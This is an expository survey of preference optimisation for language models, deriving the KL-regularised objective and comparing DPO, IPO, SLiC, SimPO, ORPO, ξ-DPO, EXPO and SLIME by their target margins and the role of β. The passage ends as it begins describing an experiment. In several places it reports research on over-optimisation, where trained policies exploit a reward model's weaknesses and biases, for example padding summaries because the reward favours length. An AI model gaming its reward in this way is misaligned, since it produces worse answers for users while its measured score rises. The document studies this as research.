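# Preference optimisation losses for language models: regularisation parameters and risk sensitivity

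## From preference judgements to a regularised training objective

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which answers are better. A person, or another AI system standing in for one, reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Training then raises the probability of answers like the chosen one. Unrestricted, this process can damage the model, so most versions include a regularisation term, a part of the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Much of the research on these methods concerns how large that penalty should be, and whether the objective should depend only on the average quality of the answers or also on the worst and best of them.

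Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three training methods that they apply afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions. Preference training adjusts style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

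### The policy, the reference model and the preference pair

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and an answer is the text the model returns. The model generates an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for each prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π(y | x).

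A pretrained model mostly continues text. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and the Gregorian calendar. Developers address this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts and good answers, usually from human experts, and train the model to give those answers a high probability.

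The reference model, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the model at this point. The policy starts out identical to it and then changes, so comparing the two measures how far the policy has drifted. Developers who work with public preference data may not have the model that produced the answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) handle this case by training a substitute reference model on the preferred answers alone.

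Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A prompt together with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is called a preference pair. The pair doesn't include the reason for the choice. The person may have preferred GPT-4's answer for the correct name, the caveat or the fuller sentence, and only many other pairs can separate these explanations.

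Numerical scores would carry more information per answer than choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy changed. Choices are also noisy. When these researchers picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers closely, yet researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs. A usable model of preferences therefore has to allow people to choose either text in the same pair.

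### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of zero gives even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by modelling a noisy judge who perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow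 the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

Because the formula uses only differences between rewards, adding the same constant to every answer's reward changes no prediction. We can therefore learn from preference pairs how much better one answer is than another, but not how good either is in absolute terms. The model also fails to capture some patterns in people's preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to groups of annotators who want different things. A single reward function cannot represent a cycle, and it blends the groups into one.

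To estimate the rewards, developers fit a reward model. They usually take a pretrained or fine-tuned language model, remove the final layer that predicts tokens, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the parameters to minimise the average, over all preference pairs, of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. As Liu and colleagues note, with a linear output layer on fixed features this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

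The fitted reward only approximates what people want. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on up to about 64,000 comparisons of summaries, and one with 6.7 billion parameters approached the accuracy of a single human labeller. It still favoured longer summaries, which gives a policy trained to maximise such a score an incentive to pad its output. When labellers' edits both improved and shortened a summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

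### The objective and the reasons for the penalty

The training objective combines the reward with a charge for drift. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the answers that the policy generates; risk-sensitive methods replace this average. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution over answers differs from the reference model's. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase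 reward.

One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to its training data, which covers a limited range and comes mostly from models close to the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisation policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asking labellers to compare the output with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, quality fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This is usually called over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The models were small by present standards, but six years later Liu and colleagues still justify the penalty by the danger that a policy will exploit the reward model's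 weaknesses.

The penalty also keeps the text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Without a penalty, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Labellers judged only the style of each continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. A bug in the same project showed that the reward's effect on style is separate from the penalty's effect on fluency. In one run, the bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the text regularised towards natural language, and the policy wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, which labellers had been told to rate lowest.

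Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward model. If the objective contains only average reward, any probability on a second-best answer lowers the score, so the optimum puts all of its probability on the best answer, or splits it among answers that tie for first place. Even for a task such as translation, where a single best output might seem enough, they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is frequently poor. I think their argument is right about the mathematics, though the value of diversity depends on the task.

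### The closed-form optimum

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For any policy π, the objective for that prompt equals β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief about which answers to give and the exponentiated reward as the evidence that updates it.

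An example with two answers shows what β does. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer (reward 1) with probability 0.1 and a poor answer (reward 0) with probability 0.9. The optimal policy multiplies the initial 1 to 9 odds of good to poor by exp(1/β). At β = 1, the weights are 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272 for the good answer and 0.9 for the poor one, so the probability of the good answer rises to 0.272 / 1.172, or about 0.23.

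| β | Factor applied to the odds | Optimal probability of the good answer | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.109 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.232 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.451 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 1 the optimal policy still gives the poor answer more than three times in four, because the KL penalty for moving further from the reference model would outweigh the gain in reward. A policy that always gave the good answer would have a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.30, and would score 1 − 2.30 = −1.30. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.10, and the optimum scores about 0.16. At β = 0.1 the penalty for always giving the good answer is only 0.23, so the optimal policy gives it almost every time.

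Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues set this scale by normalising their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

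In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers either approach the optimum by reinforcement learning or rearrange the formula so that Z(x) cancels, which is the basis of direct losses such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Training can stop well short of the optimum. In an experiment with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy by reweighting a large number of samples from the starting model. After two million training continuations, their policy was still significantly below the estimated optimum, but longer training largely closed the gap.

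### Online and offline training

In online training, the current policy keeps generating new answers, a reward model or other judge scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of those that score well. The training data therefore change along with the policy. In offline training, developers collect a dataset of preference pairs once and train only on those pairs, as in the original form of DPO. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, but if the policy drifts towards a new kind of bad answer, the fixed dataset may contain no example that would correct it. Some methods apply a preference loss to pairs drawn from the current policy, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats this as a bridge between online and offline training.

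Early comparisons favoured online training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a clear advantage for it that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain on its own. The offline policies became good at picking the better answer of a pair but were weaker at producing good answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds theoretical support for online training, proving an exponential separation between learners that sample only from the starting policy and learners that keep sampling from the current one.

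However, the advantage depends on the judge. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offline and online DPO used the same external reward model, but offline DPO improved on its baseline and held the gain, while online DPO stayed near the baseline throughout. The paper attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas the offline version used the model only once, to label the data. The advantage also depends on the amount of preference data. In experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), offline methods did better when labels were few and online methods did better when there were more.

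## The main losses and the margin each one aims for

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the closed-form optimum of the penalised objective, and many later losses modify theirs. The losses differ mainly in the margin they target between the preferred and rejected answers, and in how they behave once training has reached it.

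### Deriving the DPO loss

The optimal policy for a reward r is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x). The formula also runs backwards: given a policy, we can ask which reward would make it optimal. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward, which is positive for answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does. The second term contains Z(x), which nobody can compute but which depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a preference pair share the same prompt, so when we subtract one reward from the other, β log Z(x) cancels:

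r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β × Δ, where

Δ = log(π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

Here the margin Δ is the policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers minus the reference model's gap. It is zero for every pair when training begins, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. At a margin of 5, the policy's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the rejected one are e⁵, or about 148, times the reference model's odds.

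The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in rewards, so it now predicts that a judge will choose y_w with probability σ(βΔ). DPO replaces π* with the policy in training and minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(βΔ).

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. Two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each family of such rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π / π_ref), as long as the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability. The substitution therefore doesn't restrict which preferences or optimal policies can be represented. They also extended the derivation to rankings of more than two answers.

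DPO's link to the KL penalty is weaker than its derivation may suggest. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, and its loss does not measure KL divergence during training. This did little visible harm in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's summaries. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

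### DPO, IPO and SLiC as functions of the margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put DPO and its relatives into one family by treating preference learning as binary classification. The policy classifies a pair correctly when Δ is positive. Simply counting mistakes gives a loss with no slope to follow, so statisticians have long replaced the count with smoother curves. Any such curve f becomes a preference loss f(βΔ), provided that it slopes downwards at Δ = 0, so that training begins by favouring the preferred answer. Three standard curves correspond to existing methods:

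- DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which is another way of writing −log σ(βΔ).
- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the squared loss, (βΔ − 1)².
- SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ). The original method also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out.

The original form of IPO is (Δ − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at half the margin of Tang and colleagues' version above. At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5 in the original and 10 in theirs, so a β tuned for one will be wrong for the other. All the IPO figures below use the original form.

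The slopes of these curves determine how strongly training pushes the two answers in a pair apart. The percentages below are for β = 0.1 and are relative to each loss's slope at Δ = 0. DPO's slope falls gradually, to 76% at Δ = 5, 20% at Δ = 22 and about 1% at Δ = 50, but never reaches zero. The hinge loss keeps its full slope up to Δ = 10, then drops to zero slope. IPO's slope shrinks linearly, reaches zero at Δ = 5 and then reverses, so at Δ = 10 training pulls the two answers back together as strongly as it first pushed them apart.

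The losses differ less early in training, when Δ is close to 0. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around Δ = 0 and obtain, apart from a constant, a term proportional to the average of Δ, which rewards separating the answers, and a term proportional to the average of Δ², which penalises moving away from the reference model. To this approximation, every smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO, with a regularisation strength set by β and by the ratio of the loss curve's second derivative to its first. That ratio is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO needs a larger β for the same regularisation.

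The Δ² term measures drift on the answers in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence measures drift on the answers that the current policy generates. Tang and colleagues built a small example in which the Δ² term has several minima, some far from the reference model, so reducing it locally need not reduce the KL divergence. The two rise and fall together while the policy is close to its starting point.

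### Why the targets differ

Suppose that 90% of judges prefer one answer to another. The average DPO loss over many judgements is then 0.9 × (−log σ(βΔ)) + 0.1 × (−log σ(−βΔ)), and it is lowest when the prediction σ(βΔ) equals 0.9. Solving for the margin gives

Δ = (1/β) × log(0.9 / 0.1),

which is about 22 when β = 0.1. A margin of that size multiplies the reference model's odds by roughly 3.5 billion.

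IPO comes from a different objective. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider policies that maximise the average of Ψ(p), minus the usual KL penalty. Here p is the probability that the policy's answer beats a comparison answer, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) gives the same optimum as DPO and reward-based training. This function heavily rewards increases in win probabilities that are already close to 1. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to Ψ, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, so the same increases add 0.1 and 0.009.

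The IPO optimum sets Δ equal to the difference between the two answers' average win rates, divided by β. Suppose each answer is compared against an equal mix of the two answers and has an even chance against itself. The better answer's average win rate is then ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7, and the worse one's is 0.3, so Δ = (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 4. If every judge agrees, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and Δ = 5.

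| Share of judges who prefer the answer | DPO optimum (β = 0.1) | IPO optimum (β = 0.1) | Hinge optimum (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | anything from −10 to 10 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 | 10 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4 | 10 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 | 10 or more |

IPO's optimal margins also depend on which answers the dataset compares. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this dependence to separate the effect of sampling from that of the reference model. If three answers A, B and C are equally common and every judge ranks them in that order, the optimal margin is 3.3 between A and B and 6.7 between A and C. The loss has a target of 5 for every pair, but the A-B and B-C margins must add up to the A-C margin, so the optimum is a compromise.

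One drawback of IPO's bounded target, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, is that the target margin is the same for every labelled pair, however different the two answers are in quality. The loss therefore trains the model hard to separate answers that are nearly equal, and limits the separation when one answer is clearly better. For example, the target would be the same whether the rejected answer was slightly clumsy or gave a dangerous instruction.

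### The unanimous-preference argument

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because they think that DPO loses its regularisation when judges agree. Their argument has four premises:

1. At its optimum, DPO makes the predicted preference σ(βΔ) equal to the share of judges who chose the answer.
2. The function σ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so if every judge chose the same answer, no finite value of βΔ is large enough.
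3. If βΔ must be infinite, Δ must be infinite too, whatever positive value β has. The optimal policy then never gives the rejected answer, however often the reference model gave it.
4. Preference datasets usually hold very few judgements of each pair, so the recorded preference is often unanimous even when people in general disagree.

On such data, β therefore no longer limits how far the optimum lies from the reference model. Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and a single judge's record is always unanimous. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, note that some public datasets have exactly one label per pair, and that on them the minimisers of the DPO loss are independent of the reference model.

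The choice between a finite and an infinite margin matters more when the reference model rarely gives the preferred answer. Suppose that only two answers are possible. If the reference model produces each half the time, an infinite margin gives a KL divergence of 0.69 and IPO's margin of 5 gives 0.65, so the two losses lead to nearly the same model. If it produces the preferred answer once in a thousand times, a margin of 5 raises that answer's probability to about 13%, with a KL divergence of 0.51, while an infinite margin raises it to 100%, with a KL divergence of 6.9.

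With β = 0.1, unanimity makes little difference, because DPO's finite target of 22 would also raise that rare answer to nearly 100%. It matters when a developer raises β to 1 to restrain the policy. DPO's optimum then gives the rare answer less than 1% of the time with 90% agreement, but still gives it every time with full agreement.

Azar and colleagues argue that reward-based training, which fits the same labels, avoids this problem in practice because reward models underfit. An underfitted reward model assigns finite rewards even where the ideal reward gap is infinite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

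### Replies to the argument

However, no training run reaches an infinite margin. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so each further increase takes longer. In a simplified model where training adjusts Δ directly with a small, constant learning rate, reaching a margin of 44 takes about eight times as many steps as reaching 22. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can reduce the overfitting. Hu and colleagues observe that policies trained with DPO may still resemble the reference model, more so when β is larger. They attribute this to implicit constraints on training, including early stopping and weight decay, which pulls the parameters slightly towards zero.

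This reply explains why DPO often works, but part of the objection still holds. If the regularisation comes from stopping training, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves, and β loses its meaning from the derivation. Two developers using the same data and β can produce models at very different distances from the reference model.

The argument also assumes that the probability of each answer can be set independently, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. Suppose a dataset contains a hundred similar pairs, and judges chose the cautious answer in ninety of them and the bold one in ten. A model that cannot tell the pairs apart must give them all the same margin, and the loss is lowest when that margin is 22, the same as for a single pair with 90% agreement. This limit on the margin disappears if the model is large enough,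 or trains for long enough, to memorise each pair separately.

Label smoothing changes the loss to allow for a small probability ε that each recorded choice is wrong. The developer minimises −(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ). With ε = 0.1, a unanimous pair has the same target as one with 90% agreement, a margin of 22 at β = 0.1, and the target again shrinks as β rises. This answers the argument mathematically, but it adds a second parameter and assumes the same error rate for pairs that divide people as for pairs on which everyone would agree.

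Tang and colleagues defend the logistic loss on more practical grounds. They argue that preferences are almost never deterministic and that the loss behaves reasonably well when they aren't. In their summarisation experiments, the losses performed about equally once each had a suitable β, which is good evidence against treating IPO as a general improvement on DPO. This doesn't resolve the problem with datasets that have a single label per pair, because those labels are deterministic even when people's preferences vary.

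IPO's squared loss keeps the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that neither IPO nor DPO controls the probability of each answer separately. For example, if the preferred answer becomes 100 times less likely and the rejected one 14,800 times less likely, the margin is 5 and the IPO loss at β = 0.1 is zero, even though the lost probability has gone to other answers that no judge has seen.

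### Losses without a reference model

DPO and IPO both need the reference model's probabilities, so developers usually keep a second model in memory. SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, removes it. The policy's own log-probability becomes the reward, divided by the length of the answer. Write s_w and s_l for the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, present it, is

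−log σ(β(s_w − s_l) − γ).

The division by length is necessary because every additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability. At an average of −1 per token, a 100-token answer totals −100 and a 200-token answer totals −200, even though their tokens are equally predictable on average. The scale β determines how quickly the loss saturates, and γ is a target margin that the scaled gap should exceed.

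SimPO's training doesn't stop at the target margin γ. With 90% agreement, the loss is lowest when s_w − s_l is about (γ + 2.2) / β, and with full agreement it keeps falling as the gap grows, as in DPO. Raheja and Pochhi list the target margin as SimPO's regularisation, but raising γ pushes the policy harder, towards a wider gap. The policy stays near its starting point because training begins there, the learning rate is small, the run is short and the gradient fades.

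Fan and colleagues interpret γ as a stand-in for the reference model. If we divide DPO's log-ratios by length and expand them, the reference model's scaled gap between the two answers appears where SimPO has γ. SimPO therefore replaces this gap, which differs from pair to pair, with one constant. A constant that is far too large for the data can give very poor results. Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, on pairs whose answers were close in quality, with β = 2. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 49% at γ = 1, 47% at γ = 3 and 3% at γ = 6. On pairs with larger differences, with β = 10, the same changes in γ moved the win rate by little more than one percentage point.

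ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, drops the reference model in a different way. It adds a weighted preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so one stage of training replaces two:

supervised loss on y_w + λ × (−log σ(log(odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)))).

The odds of an answer are p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and the preference term is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The supervised term regularises the policy by keeping the preferred answers likely, which neither DPO nor SimPO does. Because this term uses only the preferred answers in the data, ORPO does not specifically preserve abilities that those answers don't use.

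In Fan and colleagues' comparison, dropping the reference model gave no consistent advantage. They report length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline's. On Llama 3 8B, SimPO scored 43.8%, DPO 40.2% and ORPO 31.6%. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 30.2%, ORPO 24.0% and DPO 20.3%. The SimPO figures come from careful tuning of both its parameters.

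### Recent attempts to replace the parameters

The difficulty of tuning β and γ together led Fan and colleagues to ξ-DPO, which has one parameter. They replace the gap s_w − s_l with a ratio,

m = (s_w − s_l) / |s_w + s_l|,

which always lies between −1 and 1. With averages of −0.8 and −1.2, for example, m is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. Any scale factor would appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so β cancels. The loss is the square of ξ − m, with one change: once m exceeds the target ξ, a function called LeakyReLU shrinks the difference, so that the loss almost stops acting on that pair.

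Fan and colleagues choose ξ from the data. Before training, they compute m for every pair with the initial model. They set ξ at the 95th percentile when a strong reward model chose between close answers, or at the 99.9th when a weaker one chose between answers further apart. This brings the initial model back into the method as a single number. On four combinations of model and dataset, ξ-DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than SimPO's. AlphaDPO, which uses a reference model to adapt SimPO's margin to each pair, did slightly better than ξ-DPO on one of the four.

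Removing LeakyReLU cut the win rate on one Llama 3 dataset from 57.5% to 21.7%. Without it, the squared loss pulled well-separated answers back towards ξ, just as IPO pulls margins back to 5. The rule for choosing ξ looks robust, but the tests covered only the 90th to 95th percentiles on one dataset and the 97th to 99.9th on another. Developers also still have to decide which kind of dataset they have.

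Hu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to DPO and IPO. Both losses depend on the policy only through Δ, and for almost any set of labels both can fall further when Δ moves away from zero. They therefore move the policy even on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in this family can improve the policy on bad prompts and leave it ideal on good ones. Their alternative, EXPO (explicit preference optimisation), comes in two versions. One adds a penalty to a preference term:

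log(1 + π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x)) + λ × KL(π_ref ‖ π).

When 90% of labels agree, the preference term alone is minimised at odds of 9 to 1, whereas DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds by 3.5 billion. The KL divergence here averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the usual penalty averages over the policy's. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an answer that the reference model might give, so even unanimous labels cannot reduce that answer's probability to zero at the optimum.

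The other version uses the policy's probability of giving y_w when the choice is only between the two answers. It pulls this probability towards a weighted average of the reference model's probability and the share of judges who prefer y_w, with weight λ on the reference model. If the reference model's probability is 50% and λ is 0.5, the target is 70% when nine in ten judges prefer y_w and 75% when all do.

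In a test with three possible answers and ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO recovered those probabilities when the penalty was very small, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first answer. Both versions of EXPO also had higher win rates than DPO and IPO when Hu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The theoretical result depends on their definition of the ideal policy, which gives answers in proportion to their support. If there are only two answers, the one that loses nine comparisons in ten is still given a tenth of the time. That suits questions on which reasonable people differ, but a developer would want a dangerous losing answer removed, as DPO tends to do.

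*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) is designed to keep good answers from losing probability. Its loss uses no reference model and has three terms. The first, an anchoring term, raises the likelihood of the preferred answer, as in ORPO. The second penalises very low probabilities for individual tokens of the rejected answer, since that answer may still contain correct grammar and sound reasoning. The third widens the gap s_w − s_l up to a hard margin of 1.5, where its gradient becomes zero, and a soft margin of 1.0 makes the gradient shrink before that point.

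SLIME was tested on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using MT-Bench, on which a language model grades answers out of ten. Gemma 3 4B scored 6.15 when trained with SLIME, 5.15 with DPO and 5.03 with SimPO, while the supervised model that all three methods started from scored 4.71. Removing SLIME's anchoring term lowered its score to 5.21, a bigger drop than removing any other part caused, so most of the gain seems to come from this term's ordinary supervision on preferred answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, DPO scored higher than SLIME on Llama 3.2 3B, and the two were within the margin of error on Qwen3 4B.

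SimPO did badly in these tests. With it, Gemma 3's Arena-Hard score fell from 7.6 to 0.7, which Afanasyev and Iov take as evidence that the policy unlearned good answers. However, they used the same SimPO parameter settings for all three models, and Fan and colleagues' results show how much poor settings can hurt performance. SLIME has seven parameters, which its developers list among its limitations.

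The table sets β = 0.1 for the three losses that use Δ. For ORPO and the first version of EXPO, the 90% column gives the optimum of the preference term alone. In the second version of EXPO, P is the policy's probability of choosing y_w from the pair, and P_ref is the same probability under the reference model.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Parameters | Target at 90% agreement | Target at 100% agreement |
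|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | β | Δ = 22 | infinite |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | β | Δ = 4 | Δ = 5 |
| SLiC (hinge part) | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | β | Δ = 10 | Δ of 10 or more |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(s_w − s_l) − γ) | β, γ | s_w − s_l ≈ (γ + 2.1) / β | infinite |
| ORPO | supervised loss + λ × odds-ratio term | λ | log odds ratio = 2.2 | infinite for the odds-ratio term |
| ξ-DPO | LeakyReLU(ξ − m)² | ξ | m = 0.8ξ | m = ξ |
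| EXPO, first version | log(1 + π(y_l) / π(y_w)) + λ × KL(π_ref ‖ π) | λ | odds of 9 to 1 | finite, set by λ |
| EXPO, second version | (P − λP_ref − (1 − λ))² | λ | P = λP_ref + 0.9(1 − λ) | P = λP_ref + (1 − λ) |
| SLIME | anchor + token penalty + gap term | seven | no simple formula | gap term stops at s_w − s_l = 1.5 |

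## What β controls during training

DPO would reach its target margins only if training ran forever. Real runs end earlier, and the closed-form optimum does not predict how β affects their progress. Lowering β raises the target margin but also shrinks each training step. When β is very small, the smaller steps outweigh the higher target, and the policy finishes closer to the reference model.

### A price, a noise scale and a gradient multiplier

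In the penalised objective, β is the weight on KL divergence from the reference model. Moving further from that model improves the objective only if average reward rises by more than β for each extra unit of divergence.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's β also reflects an assumption about how reliable the judgements are. The standard Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale of the noise in judges' perceptions at 1. If the scale is instead s, the probability of choosing y_w becomes σ((r_w − r_l) / s), where r_w and r_l are the two answers' rewards. Substituting the implicit rewards gives σ((KL penalty weight / s) × Δ), so the β in the DPO loss is the KL penalty weight divided by the noise scale. Preference data cannot separate the two, because a weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives exactly the same loss as a weight of 0.2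 with a noise scale of 2.

If 90% of judges prefer one answer, the implied difference in quality is smaller when the judges are careful than when they are careless, because careful judges detect small differences more reliably. A smaller difference justifies less drift from the reference model. A larger β can therefore mean either a heavier penalty on drift or more careful judges, and both readings lead to a smaller target margin.

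The effect of β on the gradient pulls the other way. The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ). The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and here z is βΔ, so the chain rule brings out an extra factor of β:

gradient with respect to Δ = −β σ(−βΔ).

At the start of training, Δ is zero and σ(0) is ½, so the gradient for every pair is −β/2. Halving β halves this initial gradient but doubles the target margin.

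A larger β makes updates stronger at the start of training, but they weaken sooner because the factor σ(−βΔ) shrinks faster as the margin Δ grows. At the start, the gradient weight βσ(−βΔ) is five times as large at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.002. By the time the margin reaches 300, the weight has fallen to 0.0005 at β = 0.01 and 0.0007 at β = 0.002.

### Drift from the reference model at different values of β

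Kruzhilov measured the result on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, using about 36,000 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies each parameter's gradient by the learning rate to get the size of the step. The learning rate was the same in every run. Each of the four main values of β had five runs with different random seeds.

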